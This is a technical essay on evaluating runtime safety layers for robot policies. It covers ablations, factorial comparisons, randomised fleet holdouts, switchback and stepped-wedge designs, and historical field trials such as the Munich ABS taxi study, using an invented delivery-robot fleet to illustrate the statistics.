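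A safety layer's benefit is much harder to judge without runs in which the layer is off. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that detects failures during a task and starts a prepared recovery. In 40 trials of packing reels with a real robot, all with the monitor on, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, 13 of the recoveries worked, and the robot completed 35 trials. If each of the 13 recovered failures would otherwise have ended a separate trial, the robot would have completed 22 trials without the monitor. If the policy would sometimes have succeeded on a second attempt without help, the monitor's benefit was smaller.

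Simulations can also show how the layer's effect changes with the environment while the policy stays the same. Agarwal and Raghunathan's layer prevented three quarters of collisions when the obstacle stood still (the rate fell from 83.5% to 21.2%), but only about two fifths when it moved back and forth over 30 centimetres (from 59.6% to 36.5%). A layer can also raise task success in one environment and lower it in another. *VLSA* (2025) introduced an earlier layer, AEGIS, and reports that it improved both safety and task success. When Agarwal and Raghunathan ran AEGIS, task success rose from 60.0% to 64.9% with still obstacles, but fell from 65.4% to 53.7% when the obstacle moved 15 centimetres and stopped. AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start, so it was probably steering the arm around a place that the obstacle had left.

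### A layer that stopped the robot

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a fixed planner chooses among robot skills that change through retraining. A governance layer checks each action before the robot carries it out. They injected unsafe commands and tested the layer on six simulated tasks, running 50 episodes of each task with the layer on and 50 with it off. The layer removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on the five single-arm tasks, but the robot completed none of the six tasks while the layer was on.

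The cause was a misplaced keep-out zone. The settings defined a zone reaching 5 centimetres from the centre of the simulated world in each horizontal direction, and the code added an 8-centimetre margin. The arm had to pass through this box to do its work. Whenever its hand was inside, the layer replaced the entire command with zeros, even if the command would have moved the hand back out.

In the layer's original test, a second defect kept the layer from receiving the hand's position. The test program looked for the position under a name that the simulator's software never filled in, so it used zeros instead. The layer therefore checked the same point at every step, wherever the arm was, and blocked every action because that point lay inside the keep-out zone. Qin and colleagues corrected this for the 50-episode tests, but the misplaced zone alone still made the layer discard 75% to 100%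 of commands, depending on the task.

The discarded commands are better evidence of the problem than the success rates. Five of the six tasks had no successes with the layer on or off, and untrained policies controlled the arm in four of those. On the sixth task, which uses two arms, success fell from 2% to zero with the layer on, a difference of one episode in 50. The layer removed only 35% of violations on that task because it monitored just the first arm.

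The original test recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not task success. A layer that rejects every action gets the best possible score on such a test. Qin and colleagues withdrew their safety claim for the layer. They say a repaired version would have to enforce its limits while the robot completes tasks as often as it does without the layer. They also recommend running a known good movement through the layer before testing it with unsafe commands, because limits that block all movement will pass every adversarial test.

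### Why the configuration is part of the policy version

An ablation also fails if the policy changes between the two sets of runs, and this can happen even if nobody touches the neural network. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, examines the step that converts a network's output into physical movement. Many robot policies output numbers on a standard scale, and a stored table gives the real range for each direction of movement. For an output *z*, the movement is

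$$a = q_{\text{low}} + z\,(q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}})$$

where the two *q* values are near the smallest and largest movements in the training data. If the correct range is −1 to 1, an output of 0.5 means no movement. With a table from another dataset whose range is −0.4 to 1, the same output produces a movement of 0.3.

Tai replayed recorded demonstrations that had succeeded in simulation, but with tables from related datasets, which an engineer could easily select by mistake. Successes fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28 in one set of tasks and from 26 of 26 to none in another. With a table only a quarter of the way from the right values to the wrong ones, 17 of the 28 still succeeded. Because the recordings were fixed, nothing in the runs could correct the errors. A working policy might compensate for some of them, since it sees the results of its movements through the camera.

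Tai therefore defines the executable policy as the network together with its input processing, its output format, the conversion table and the controller's conventions, such as how often it sends commands. An operator who records only the network's version number could run v2 with one conversion table in the layer-on tests and another in the layer-off tests, and would attribute the difference in results to the layer. For a fair test, "the same policy version" has to mean that all these parts are the same.

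Settings that seem harmless without the layer can matter when it is on. Agarwal and Raghunathan sped up the policy by shortening its input and halving the number of calculation steps behind each set of movements, without changing the network's weights. Task success fell by a statistically significant 4.2 percentage points with the layer on and did not change significantly with it off. This suggests an interaction but does not establish one, because the two drops may still be about the same size. Testing for an interaction requires comparing them directly.

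### Testing each policy with and without the layer

A full factorial test makes that comparison by running every policy version with and without the layer. Corsi and colleagues report a comparison of this kind in simulation, where two controllers did the same indoor navigation task under the same obstacle rules. It is not quite a full factorial test, because each controller had its own separately trained module for choosing actions.

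| Controller | Success, layer off | Success, layer on | Violations, layer off | Violations, layer on | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom-built | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Pretrained VLA | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |

The layer prevented about twice as many violations with the VLA controller as with the custom one, but it reduced the VLA's task success by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the custom controller. The VLA completed more tasks than the custom controller with the layer off but fewer with it on, so a team that compared them only with the layer off would choose the controller that performs worse on tasks once the layer is added.

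*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) provides more indirect evidence. The study used SafeContract, a layer that limits a robot's commanded positions and speeds, with three learned policies in simulation. It also examined which signals predict that a policy will fail its task. Jerky motion scored 0.88 as a predictor of failure, where 0.5 is chance, for VQ-BeT, a policy that builds movements from a fixed set of codes. It scored 0.41 on the same task for Diffusion Policy, which produces smoother movements. A layer that intervened whenever motion became jerky might therefore help the first policy but interrupt the second unnecessarily. Gupta did not test such a layer or measure how many incidents SafeContract prevented.

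Gupta measured the layer's effect on task success and found no significant loss for any of the three policies. For Diffusion Policy, success went from 58% to 57%, with 200 episodes in each condition. For ACT, a policy that controlled a two-armed robot, it went from 62% to 56%, with 50 episodes in each. The ACT result is compatible with a true loss of 25 percentage points, so it is not good evidence that the layer is harmless for that policy.

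A safety layer can have different effects on different policies, even if it was designed independently of them. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a monitor to predict whether a fallback controller could restore a humanoid robot's balance within three seconds. They propose using it with any task policy that is less robust than the fallback. The monitor would still help less with a policy that rarely lets the robot lose its balance than with one that often does.

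In the invented fleet's busy season, the layer lowers v1's rate from 2.00 to 1.40 incidents per 1,000 hours and v2's from 1.20 to 1.08. On the additive scale, the interaction is the difference between the layer's two effects:

$$(1.08-1.20)-(1.40-2.00)=+0.48$$

An interaction of zero would mean that the layer prevents the same number of incidents under both versions. Here it prevents 0.48 fewer per 1,000 hours under v2, or nearly ten fewer a week. On the ratio scale, the calculation divides the two relative rates:

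$$\frac{1.08/1.20}{1.40/2.00}=\frac{0.90}{0.70}\approx1.29$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the layer prevents the same percentage of incidents under both versions. The incident rate for v2 with the layer is 29% higher than it would be if the layer still prevented 30% of incidents.

The two scales can give different results. If v2 with the layer had 0.84 incidents per 1,000 hours, the ratio would be exactly 1, but the additive interaction would be 0.24. The additive figure is more useful for deciding whether the layer is worth its delays, because it is measured in incidents. The ratio is easier to apply to the quiet season, because in this fleet the layer's percentage effect is the same in both seasons.

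Measuring an interaction takes a lot of data. Suppose engineers stage 1,000 difficult crossings for each of the four combinations and record 200, 140, 120 and 108 collisions, in the same proportions as the fleet's rates. If the crossings are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.94 to 1.76, so the engineers could not rule out that the layer is equally effective under both versions. With 4,000 crossings per combination and the same proportions, the interval would be 1.10 to 1.50. Engineers have to fix the number of crossings in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval excludes 1 would produce too many false findings. Using the same simulated scenes in all four combinations can narrow the interval.

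The result would apply only to these two releases, not necessarily to others trained the same way. Qin and colleagues trained policies with the same method from three random starting points, and the policies' best success rates were 23.3%, 70.0% and 73.3%. Even if v3 comes from the same training process as v2, it still needs its own runs with the layer on and off.

### Conditions missing from the bench

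The reduction measured on a bench depends on which scenes the engineers chose. If a fifth of v2's incidents happen at driveways, and the layer prevents half of those and no others, a test made up of driveway crossings will show a 50% reduction, but the reduction in the field will be 10%.

Researchers reasonably choose scenes in which a layer can make a difference. In *Your Model Already Knows*, the moving obstacle is slow enough for a competent filter to avoid but fast enough to require constant tracking. This tests tracking well, but pedestrians do not keep to such speeds. Ahmed and Begum (2026) state the limits of their results more directly in *TAIL-Safe*. Their layer for a robot arm relies on data from a simulated copy of the workspace, and its assurance applies only while objects stay within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their expected positions and the lighting keeps them visible.

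A safety layer may also get better information in simulation than on a real robot. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, filters that received exact obstacle positions preserved task success better than filters that worked from images, with similar or fewer collisions. An operator should therefore run the bench test with the cameras and software that the fleet uses. Even then, engineers can recreate only the site conditions they know about. If salt spray clouds the cameras on one street every evening and no log records it, the test will miss it, even if engineers replay real scenes from field logs.

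People near the robots can also change their behaviour over time. Residents who learn that a robot always stops may begin to step out in front of it, and the layer would then have to prevent incidents that would not have arisen without it. A bench test with scripted pedestrians keeps their behaviour the same with the layer on and off. A short test with real people would probably end before they adapted.

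Rare events are also hard to measure on a test site because so few occur. At 1.08 incidents per 1,000 hours, nine tests of 100 hours each in ordinary operation would produce about one incident in total. Serious injuries are rarer still. Engineers can stage dangerous scenes to get more incidents, but to convert the results into a fleet rate, they need field data on how often each scene occurs. A simulator can run for millions of hours, but it can produce only the kinds of accident that its designers made possible.

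## Randomised holdouts and on-off switching in a working fleet

A randomised trial in the working fleet includes the real streets, weather and pedestrians that a bench test leaves out. In the simplest design, a computer randomly picks a holdout group of robots to run without the layer, and the operator treats the two groups, or arms, alike in every other way.

### How a holdout isolates the layer

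Suppose the operator of the invented fleet makes 200 of its 400 robots a holdout at the start of the busy season, so that each arm runs 10,000 hours a week. Both arms start with v1, receive v2 on the same day halfway through the season and continue with it into the quiet season. Leaving out chance variation, the incident rates per 1,000 hours are:

| Period | Holdout | With layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
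| Busy season, v1 | 2.00 | 1.40 | −0.60 |
| Busy season, v2 | 1.20 | 1.08 | −0.12 |
| Quiet season, v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The policy and the season both change from row to row, as they did in the fleet's original record. Within a row they are the same for both arms, so the difference between the arms is the layer's effect in those conditions. The operator doesn't need a causal graph or a list of what else changed, because a change such as salt spray clouding the cameras on one street affects both arms.

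If depot managers chose which robots went without the layer, they would probably keep it on the ones with the worst routes, and the layer would look less effective than it is. A random draw makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has recorded. Any one draw can still be uneven, and incidents also vary by chance. With v2 in the quiet season, the operator would expect ten incidents a week in the holdout and nine in the other group. Each count typically varies by about three, so the difference would become clear only over a long period.

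Leaving the holdout on v1 as a fixed baseline would mix the new policy's effect with the layer's. By the quiet season, the comparison would be between v1 alone, at 1.67, and v2 with the layer, at 0.90, so a layer that prevents 10% of incidents would appear to prevent 46%.

A short delay between the arms distorts the comparison in the same way while it lasts. If v2 reaches the robots with the layer a week before the holdout during the busy season, that week's rates are 2.00 incidents per 1,000 hours in the holdout and 1.08 with the layer, so the layer appears to prevent 0.92. If the holdout gets v2 first, the rates are 1.20 in the holdout and 1.40 with the layer, so the layer appears to cause incidents. Such delays happen easily, for example when engineers have to recheck the layer before each release. The operator can drop the affected days from the analysis, but a better option is to release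 v2 to a random half of each arm first, which turns the rollout into a full factorial test.

The analysis should also give a separate estimate for each policy version. If the three periods in the table were equally long, pooling them would give an average effect of 0.27, less than half the effect under v1 and more than twice the effect under v2.

The holdout robots should still carry the layer's sensors and run its software in shadow mode. Both groups then record incidents equally well, so the layer can't look harmful just because the robots using it log more of their incidents.

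Training can also link the arms, and this is harder to avoid. If v3 learns partly from near-collisions in the holdout, it may become safer in both arms than it would have been with the layer on every robot. The holdout still correctly measures the layer's effect on robots running v3, but a fleet without a holdout would have had a different v3.

### Switching software remotely in real cars

An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two software versions. *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (Liu, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that researchers from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities built to run such tests in cars. Whenever someone starts a car, it sends its identification number to a server, which looks up the car's group. Cars in the control group keep the settings installed on board, and cars in the treatment group receive new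 ones. Cars outside the experiment get no reply.

The team tried the system on energy-management software in 50 company cars over 18 months. Changing that software used to require rebuilding six control units, which took three months to a year. With the new system, they could change the settings or regroup the cars remotely.

A safety layer may have to brake within milliseconds, so it needs a different arrangement. Liu and colleagues suggest installing both versions on board for functions this fast and using the server only to select one. They also want every car to return to its well-tested built-in version when the connection fails.

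That rule is sensible for safety but complicates the measurement. Holdout robots that switch the layer on whenever they lose their connection may have it on exactly where driving is hardest. Counting those hours in the layer's arm would make that arm look worse. It is more reliable to count every incident in the arm to which the computer originally assigned the robot. This dilutes the measured effect a little, from 0.10 to about 0.09 if holdout robots have the layer on for a tenth of their time.

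### Randomising robots, depots or cities

Randomising individual robots gives the most units, which helps because robots of the same model are not identical. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), one policy for a phone-charging task succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one robot and in 28 of 60 on another of the same model. An operator with one robot in each group could easily have mistaken that gap for the effect of a safety layer, but such differences mostly average out with 200 robots per group.

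However, comparing robots works only if one robot's layer does not affect another robot's incidents. Statisticians call this effect interference. In a warehouse, a robot stopped by its layer can block an aisle, and a holdout robot may then clip a shelf while going round it. On the street, pedestrians can't tell which robots have the layer, so if they learn that robots usually stop, they will step out in front of both kinds. Robots that never meet can still affect each other through their remote operators, because every needless stop takes up an operator's attention and makes other robots wait longer for help.

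Interference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose v2's rates in the quiet season are still 1.00 incidents per 1,000 hours without the layer and 0.90 with it. Suppose also that delays in reaching remote operators add 0.10 to every robot's rate when half the fleet has the layer, and 0.20 when the whole fleet has it. The holdout would have a rate of 1.10 and the other arm 1.00, so the layer would appear to lower the rate by 0.10. But giving it to every robot would raise the fleet's rate from 1.00 to 1.10.

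The usual remedy is cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups of interacting robots to the same arm. If each depot has its own streets and its own remote operators, randomising depots keeps most of the interference within an arm. The estimate becomes less precise, though, because robots at one depot share their surroundings and staff. For clusters of *m* robots whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by the factor

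$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 depots of 20 robots and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 400 robots then provide about as much information as 205 independent ones.

Randomising by city removes more interference but may leave too few units for any statistical test. An operator that gives the layer to two of its four cities can choose those two in only six ways. If the layer had no effect, the two cities with it would still have the two lowest incident rates one time in six.

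### Matching a small fleet

When a fleet is small, plain random assignment can easily put most of the hard routes in one arm. In *Size matters?*, Liu, Mattos and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in a fleet of 28 Volvo cars by using the Balance Match Weighted method, which medical researchers developed for small trials.

The method starts with a period in which every car runs the same software, so that the researchers can record how each one is used. A computer then splits the cars into two random halves and fits a regression that predicts, from those records, which half a car is in. The predicted probability is the car's propensity score. If the halves are alike, the regression can't tell them apart, and every score is close to 0.5. The computer pairs each car in one half with a similar-scoring car in the other and adds up the differences:

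$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{N/2}\bigl|\rho_{i,\text{treatment}}-\rho_{i,\text{control}}\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of cars and *ρ* is the propensity score. The computer repeats this for many random splits and keeps the split with the smallest total.

Liu and colleagues observed the cars for twenty weeks, during which employees used them as family cars and made over 13,000 trips. The researchers split the cars into two groups matched on six features of each car's use. Trying more than about 500 splits improved the match almost no further. In the chosen split of 14 and 14, all the propensity scores lay between 0.45 and 0.56. One group then received new energy-management software for two weeks, and the drivers did not know the details of the test.

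The matched test had a 38% lower standard deviation in the measured outcome than a before-and-after analysis of the same cars, and a larger estimated effect (−0.180 instead of −0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1). These figures support having a control group, but they provide little evidence about the matching itself, because the researchers did not compare it with an ordinary random split. An operator who uses the method should toss a coin to decide which half gets the layer, and calculate statistical significance from the splits that the procedure could have produced.

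Matching helps much less with rare incidents. A car uses energy on every trip, so two weeks gave the Volvo team plenty of measurements. In the invented fleet, 28 robots would run 2,800 hours in two weeks and have about three incidents under v2 in the quiet season, which is too few for a useful estimate however the robots are divided.

### Switchbacks

A switchback turns the layer on and off at random times at the same sites, so permanent differences between sites matter less. All the robots at a site also have the same setting at any moment, which avoids most interference between them. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new fare algorithm. If only some drivers had the new fares, they would affect the business of the others, so the company switches the whole city at once.

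The main difficulty is carryover, the effect of one period's setting on later periods. If the layer delays morning deliveries, the robots may still be working through the backlog among the lunchtime crowds after the operator has switched the layer off. Suppose the operator tosses a coin every hour to decide whether the layer is on, and the incident rate is only halfway to its new level in the hour after each change. If the true rates are 1.00 with the layer off and 0.90 with it on, the off hours would average 0.975 and the on hours 0.925. The apparent effect would be 0.05, half the true one.

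A washout period deals with carryover by leaving out the data after each switch until the old setting's effect has faded. Bojinov and colleagues work out how often to toss a coin for the setting when an effect lasts for a known time. Tossing less often gives more stretches in which the setting stays constant long enough for the old effect to fade, but fewer independent comparisons. Under their assumptions, the design with the smallest worst-case error uses a fair coin and tosses it about once per carryover length, with longer stretches at the beginning and end.

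For a 12-hour day and a carryover of two hours, this means tossing the coin at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose the results are on, on, off, off. The analysis uses an hour only if the setting was the same in that hour and the two before it. That rules out hours 1 and 2, which have no complete history, and hours 7 and 8, which come too soon after the change. The estimate divides each remaining hour's incident count *Y* by the probability that the tosses would produce that run of settings:

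$$\hat\tau=\tfrac{1}{10}\bigl[2(Y_3+Y_4)+4(Y_5+Y_6)-4(Y_9+Y_{10})-2(Y_{11}+Y_{12})\bigr]$$

Hours 3 and 4 depend on one toss, so their probability is 1/2 and their weight is 2. Hours 5 and 6 depend on two tosses agreeing, so their weight is 4. The estimate for a single day is very noisy, but it is right on average over repeated experiments.

To test whether the layer had any effect, the analyst can keep the incident counts fixed, draw thousands of new sequences of coin tosses and recalculate the estimate for each one. If the layer had no effect, the estimate from the real sequence should be typical of the others. This test needs no assumption about how incidents vary over the day.

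With several depots, the operator can also balance the schedule. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) proposes designs in which a fixed share of units has the treatment at any time and every unit has it equally often. For example, ten of 20 depots could run the layer on any given day, with each depot running it on half the days. An unusually busy day or an unusually dangerous depot then affects both settings. In simulations and real online-shopping data, these designs gave more precise estimates than randomising each product once or switching each one independently. They still rely on units not affecting one another, so depots that share remote operators would have to switch together.

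Switchbacks suit effects that appear and fade quickly. Residents may take months to learn that robots always stop, and they won't unlearn it overnight when the operator switches the layer off. A daily switchback would miss the effect of this learning, because residents' changed behaviour would raise or lower incidents under both settings. If a new policy version, v2, arrives partway through, the operator needs on and off periods for v2 as well as v1.

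### Randomising each intervention

In most of a robot's hours the layer would never act, so the incidents in those hours only add noise to a holdout or a switchback. A micro-randomised trial instead randomises at the moment of intervention. Health researchers developed the method for phone apps that randomise several times a day whether to send a prompt. On a robot, each time the monitor detected a risk, the software would randomise whether the layer could act. The analyst would then compare what happened over, say, the next half minute when the layer was allowed to act and when it wasn't.

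A micro-randomised trial can be much more precise than a holdout. Suppose that under v2 in the quiet season, three of the 20 weekly incidents without the layer happen just after moments when it would have acted, and the layer prevents two of those three. If the software withheld half of all interventions at random, the operator would expect 1.5 incidents a week after the withheld ones and 0.5 after the others. If the operator instead held out half the fleet, it would expect ten incidents a week among the robots without the layer and nine among the rest. The difference is one incident a week in both designs, but the micro-randomised trial has less random variation from other incidents, so it would reach the same statistical precision in about a tenth of the time.

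However, it would measure something narrower. If the layer stops a robot on a crossing and a car hits the robot two minutes later, a half-minute comparison misses the collision. The trial also estimates the effect of one intervention on a robot that has the layer for the rest of the day, which may differ from the effect of removing the layer altogether.

The bigger drawback is that the software would withhold protection just when the monitor has detected danger. Few operators could justify that when a child is in front of a fast robot. Operators could instead restrict the trial to minor interventions, or randomise between two protective responses, such as slowing down and stopping.

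### Road tests that began with silent warnings

Two American field operational tests switched warning systems on only once, after a silent period. In the Automotive Collision Avoidance System test, which General Motors led in the early 2000s, 96 people took turns driving 11 cars with forward-collision warnings and adaptive cruise control. Each loan usually lasted about four weeks. The cars recorded everything from the start, but the new functions stayed off for the first week. Drivers widely liked the cruise control, but their opinions of the warnings were mixed, partly because of false alarms.

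The later Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems test combined several kinds of crash warning. Each of 108 drivers had a car for 40 days, and the warnings were silent for the first 12. Lane departures fell from 14.6 per 100 miles in the silent period to 7.6 afterwards, although drivers spent slightly more time close behind the vehicle ahead. In a parallel test with lorry drivers, the silent period lasted two of the ten months.

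Because the silent period came first, no driver had already learned from the warnings when the baseline began. But every driver also became more familiar with a borrowed car as the warnings started. A second group with silent warnings throughout would have separated the two effects. Lane departures are also a surrogate measure, a frequent event that researchers count in place of rare crashes, and halving them does not necessarily halve crashes.

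### The Munich taxi trial

In the 1980s, German researchers ran a randomised trial of anti-lock brakes (ABS) in a Munich taxi fleet, with accidents as the outcome. ABS releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second so that the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. It fits the definition of a runtime safety layer, with the human driver as the policy.

Engineers had good reason to expect ABS to reduce accidents. It had performed convincingly on test tracks, and a study of past crashes predicted that fitting it to every German car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicted that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run. The theory holds that people accept a certain level of risk and behave less cautiously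 when a device makes them safer, and that ABS does not change the level they accept.

The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with and without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. The taxis had 747 accidents in those three years, according to Wilde's account of the trial. Taxis with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had somewhat fewer accidents that were their own driver's fault and clearly more that were someone else's, perhaps because the cars behind them could not stop as quickly.

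In 1985 and 1986 the researchers recorded acceleration in ten taxis of each kind, and observers rode as passengers on 113 trips without telling the drivers why they were there. Drivers with ABS braked extremely hard more often, took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less precisely and had more conflicts with other traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in some conditions.

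Wilde also reports another year of data, in which total accidents fell sharply. The researchers attributed the fall to the taxi company, which had begun charging drivers for part of the repair costs and threatening to dismiss those with bad records. Anyone who compared only the ABS taxis before and after might have attributed the improvement to the brakes. Because the new rules applied to taxis with and without ABS, comparing the two groups still showed no overall benefit from ABS.

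The trial is good evidence that ABS did not greatly reduce accidents in these taxis, but it can't rule out a small reduction. If the two groups drove equal distances, 747 accidents determine the ratio of their accident rates only to within about 15% either way, so the trial could have missed a true reduction of 10%.

The explanation is more open to dispute than the result. The behavioural data come from two to five years after the accident data, so they can't show that careless driving cancelled out a benefit in 1981. NHTSA later studied drivers on real roads and found that, contrary to earlier test-track results, those with ABS did not drive or accelerate faster or brake harder than those without it. Its crash data suggest another way the total could stay the same, since cars with ABS had fewer collisions with other vehicles on wet roads but ran off the road more often.

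Some drivers may also have been unable to use the brakes properly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women in cars with ABS. It concluded that many drivers could not get the benefit of the system, even if they knew about it. Any of these explanations, alone or combined, could produce the Munich result. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) notes that researchers still knew little about which features of a safety measure lead people to adapt to it.

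A robot's policy can come to rely on the safety layer only through training, but the people around the robot can adapt at once. Remote operators, for instance, may watch robots with the layer less closely. Hiding which robots have the layer from the operators would prevent this during the trial, but they would still adapt after a full release, when they knew that every robot had it.

### Whether to withhold a safety layer

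The obvious objection to a holdout is that some robots run without a layer that the operator believes prevents injuries. The pedestrians who meet those robots have not agreed to take part. If one of them suffers an injury that the layer would have prevented, the operator would find it hard to justify that injury by pointing to a better estimate of the layer's effect.

Operators often don't know whether the layer will do more good than harm. ABS had excellent test results and was credibly forecast to reduce accidents, but Munich taxis fitted with it had just as many accidents as those without. A layer that brakes for shadows could cause rear-end collisions, and people harmed by needless stops have not consented either. While the net effect is in doubt, a trial exposes only part of the public to whichever option is worse, whereas releasing the layer to the whole fleet may expose everyone.

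If the layer needs a new sensor and the workshop can fit only 50 a month, most of the fleet will go without it for months whatever the operator decides. Choosing the order by lottery then deprives nobody of protection they could have had. This does not apply to a software layer that the operator could switch on everywhere in an afternoon.

An operator can also limit the harm a holdout might cause. Liu and colleagues insist that no version in a vehicle experiment may violate the safety requirements, so holdout robots would keep their certified emergency stop and go without only the additional layer. The operator could run the trial where robots move at walking pace and the usual incident is minor, such as a bumped shin. A smaller holdout reduces the harm further. With a tenth of the invented fleet in the holdout, the operator would expect one extra incident every five weeks under v2 in the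 quiet season, and six under v1 in the busy season.

A fleet experiment can use stopping rules like those in medical trials, which end a trial early when one arm is clearly doing worse. An independent group could review the incidents each month and decide whether to end the holdout or switch off the layer. Because it tests repeatedly, the group needs a stricter threshold than it would for a single analysis. If it tests a layer that has no effect at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, it has about a 19% chance of finding a false difference at some point. Liu and colleagues recommend continuing experiments with highly variable data until they reach a conclusion, which risks this error unless the test accounts for repeated looks. Serious injuries need a separate rule, such as an immediate pause and investigation after a single case.

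Uncertainty is the best of these justifications, but only until there is good evidence that the layer prevents serious injuries under the current policy. After that, keeping fast robots without it just to measure the next version is hard to defend. The operator could then randomise between the existing layer and a proposed replacement, which protects everyone but no longer measures the incident rate without a layer. It could also keep a small holdout among its slowest robots and accept that the result may not apply to the faster ones.

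## Staggered rollouts

An operator who cannot justify a permanent holdout can still decide the order in which depots receive the layer. In a staggered rollout, the depots still waiting for it serve as the comparison. The comparison ends once every depot has the layer.

### The stepped-wedge design

A stepped-wedge trial is a staggered rollout in which the groups start at randomised times. *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Hussey and Hughes, 2007) describes one in Washington State. An earlier trial had found that people treated for chlamydia or gonorrhoea were less likely to have the infection again if they received medicine to give to their partners. Because the state's county health commissioners had agreed to adopt the practice everywhere, the researchers randomised only when each of 24 county health districts would start, with six districts starting every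 six months. A robot operator could randomise its depots' starting dates in the same way.

Hussey and Hughes analyse such trials with the model

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\theta X_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

For a robot fleet, *Y* is the incident rate at depot *i* in period *j*, and *μ* is a baseline rate. The group term *α* covers lasting differences between depots, such as steeper streets. The period term *β* covers changes shared by all depots, such as the season or the policy version. *X* is 1 if the depot has the layer in that period and 0 otherwise, so *θ* is the layer's effect. The last term is chance variation.

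Leaving out the period terms biases the estimate whenever incidents would have risen or fallen anyway, because most hours without the layer come early in the rollout and most hours with it come late. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes warn in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (2017) that many published trials made this mistake.

### Two depots and a new policy

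Suppose the invented fleet has two depots of 200 robots each, both with the fleet's usual rates, and the busy season lasts eight weeks. A coin toss decides that depot A gets the layer first, in week 3. Both depots get policy v2 in week 5, and depot B gets the layer in week 7. Leaving out chance variation, the incident rates per 1,000 hours are:

| Weeks | Depot A | Depot B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
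| 1–2 | 2.00 (v1) | 2.00 (v1) | 0 |
| 3–4 | 1.40 (v1 with layer) | 2.00 (v1) | −0.60 |
| 5–6 | 1.08 (v2 with layer) | 1.20 (v2) | −0.12 |
| 7–8 | 1.08 (v2 with layer) | 1.08 (v2 with layer) | 0 |

Difference-in-differences takes the change at the depot that received the layer and subtracts the change at the depot that is still waiting:

$$\text{effect}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})$$

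With weeks 1–2 as the baseline, the layer's estimated effect is (1.40 − 2.00) − (2.00 − 2.00) = −0.60 in weeks 3–4 and (1.08 − 2.00) − (1.20 − 2.00) = −0.12 in weeks 5–6. By weeks 5–6, depot A's rate had fallen by 0.92, but depot B's had fallen by 0.80 with v2 alone. The rollout therefore recovers the layer's effect under both policies, although v2 arrived partway through.

The calculation relies on the parallel trends assumption, that depot A's rate would have changed by as much as depot B's without the layer. The two rates can differ at the start. Randomising the order makes the assumption true on average, but with only two depots, a street festival near one of them could easily spoil the comparison. In weeks 5–6 the operator would expect about 22 incidents at depot A and 24 at depot B, but the gap between two such counts typically varies by about seven through chance alone. A real rollout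 needs more depots or longer periods.

Fitting the stepped-wedge model to all eight weeks gives a single effect of −0.36, the average of −0.60 and −0.12. That is three times the layer's effect under v2, the policy the fleet now runs. Using a separate *θ* for each policy version fixes this. Leaving out the period terms produces an even larger error. Comparing each depot's weeks with and without the layer, then averaging over the two depots, gives −0.73, because the difference includes much of v2's improvement.

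Staggering can't separate two changes that arrive together. If depot A gets the layer and v2 in one release in week 3, while depot B stays on v1 without the layer, the rates in weeks 3–6 are 1.08 at A and 2.00 at B. The gap of 0.92 measures the effect of the whole release, and we can't identify the layer's share of it any more than we could from the fleet's original record.

Incidents that the layer cannot prevent can partly reveal whether something else changed at the same time. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, a study of large trucks, found that trucks with collision warnings and automatic braking had fewer rear-end crashes. They also had somewhat fewer sideswipes and crashes in which the truck left the road, even though the systems had rarely intervened in those. The study suggests that some of the trucks may have carried other safety technology as well. Similarly, if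 fewer cyclists run into parked robots as soon as a depot gets the layer, something else probably changed there.

### Ratios and differences

Parallel trends can hold for percentage changes but not for absolute ones. Suppose that under v1 in the busy season, depot A has 2.40 incidents per 1,000 hours and depot B has 1.60. Depot A then gets a layer that has no effect, just as the quiet season begins. The change of season multiplies both rates by 5/6, so depot A's rate falls by 0.40 to 2.00 and depot B's falls by 0.27 to 1.33. The difference-in-differences estimate would be that the layer prevented 0.13 incidents per 1,000 hours. If depot B had gotten the layer first instead, the estimate would be that it caused 0.13 more incidents per 1,000 hours.

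In ratios the season cancels, because both depots are at 5/6 of their earlier rates. *A general method for calculating power for GEE analysis* describes stepped-wedge models with a link function, which sets the scale on which the effects add up. With a logarithm as the link, the model for the fleet becomes

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{E}[\text{incidents}_{ij}]}{\text{exposure}_{ij}}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\theta X_{ij}$$

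and *e* to the power *θ* is the layer's rate ratio, which is 0.70 under v1. Because the logarithm applies to the expected count, weeks with no incidents cause no difficulty.

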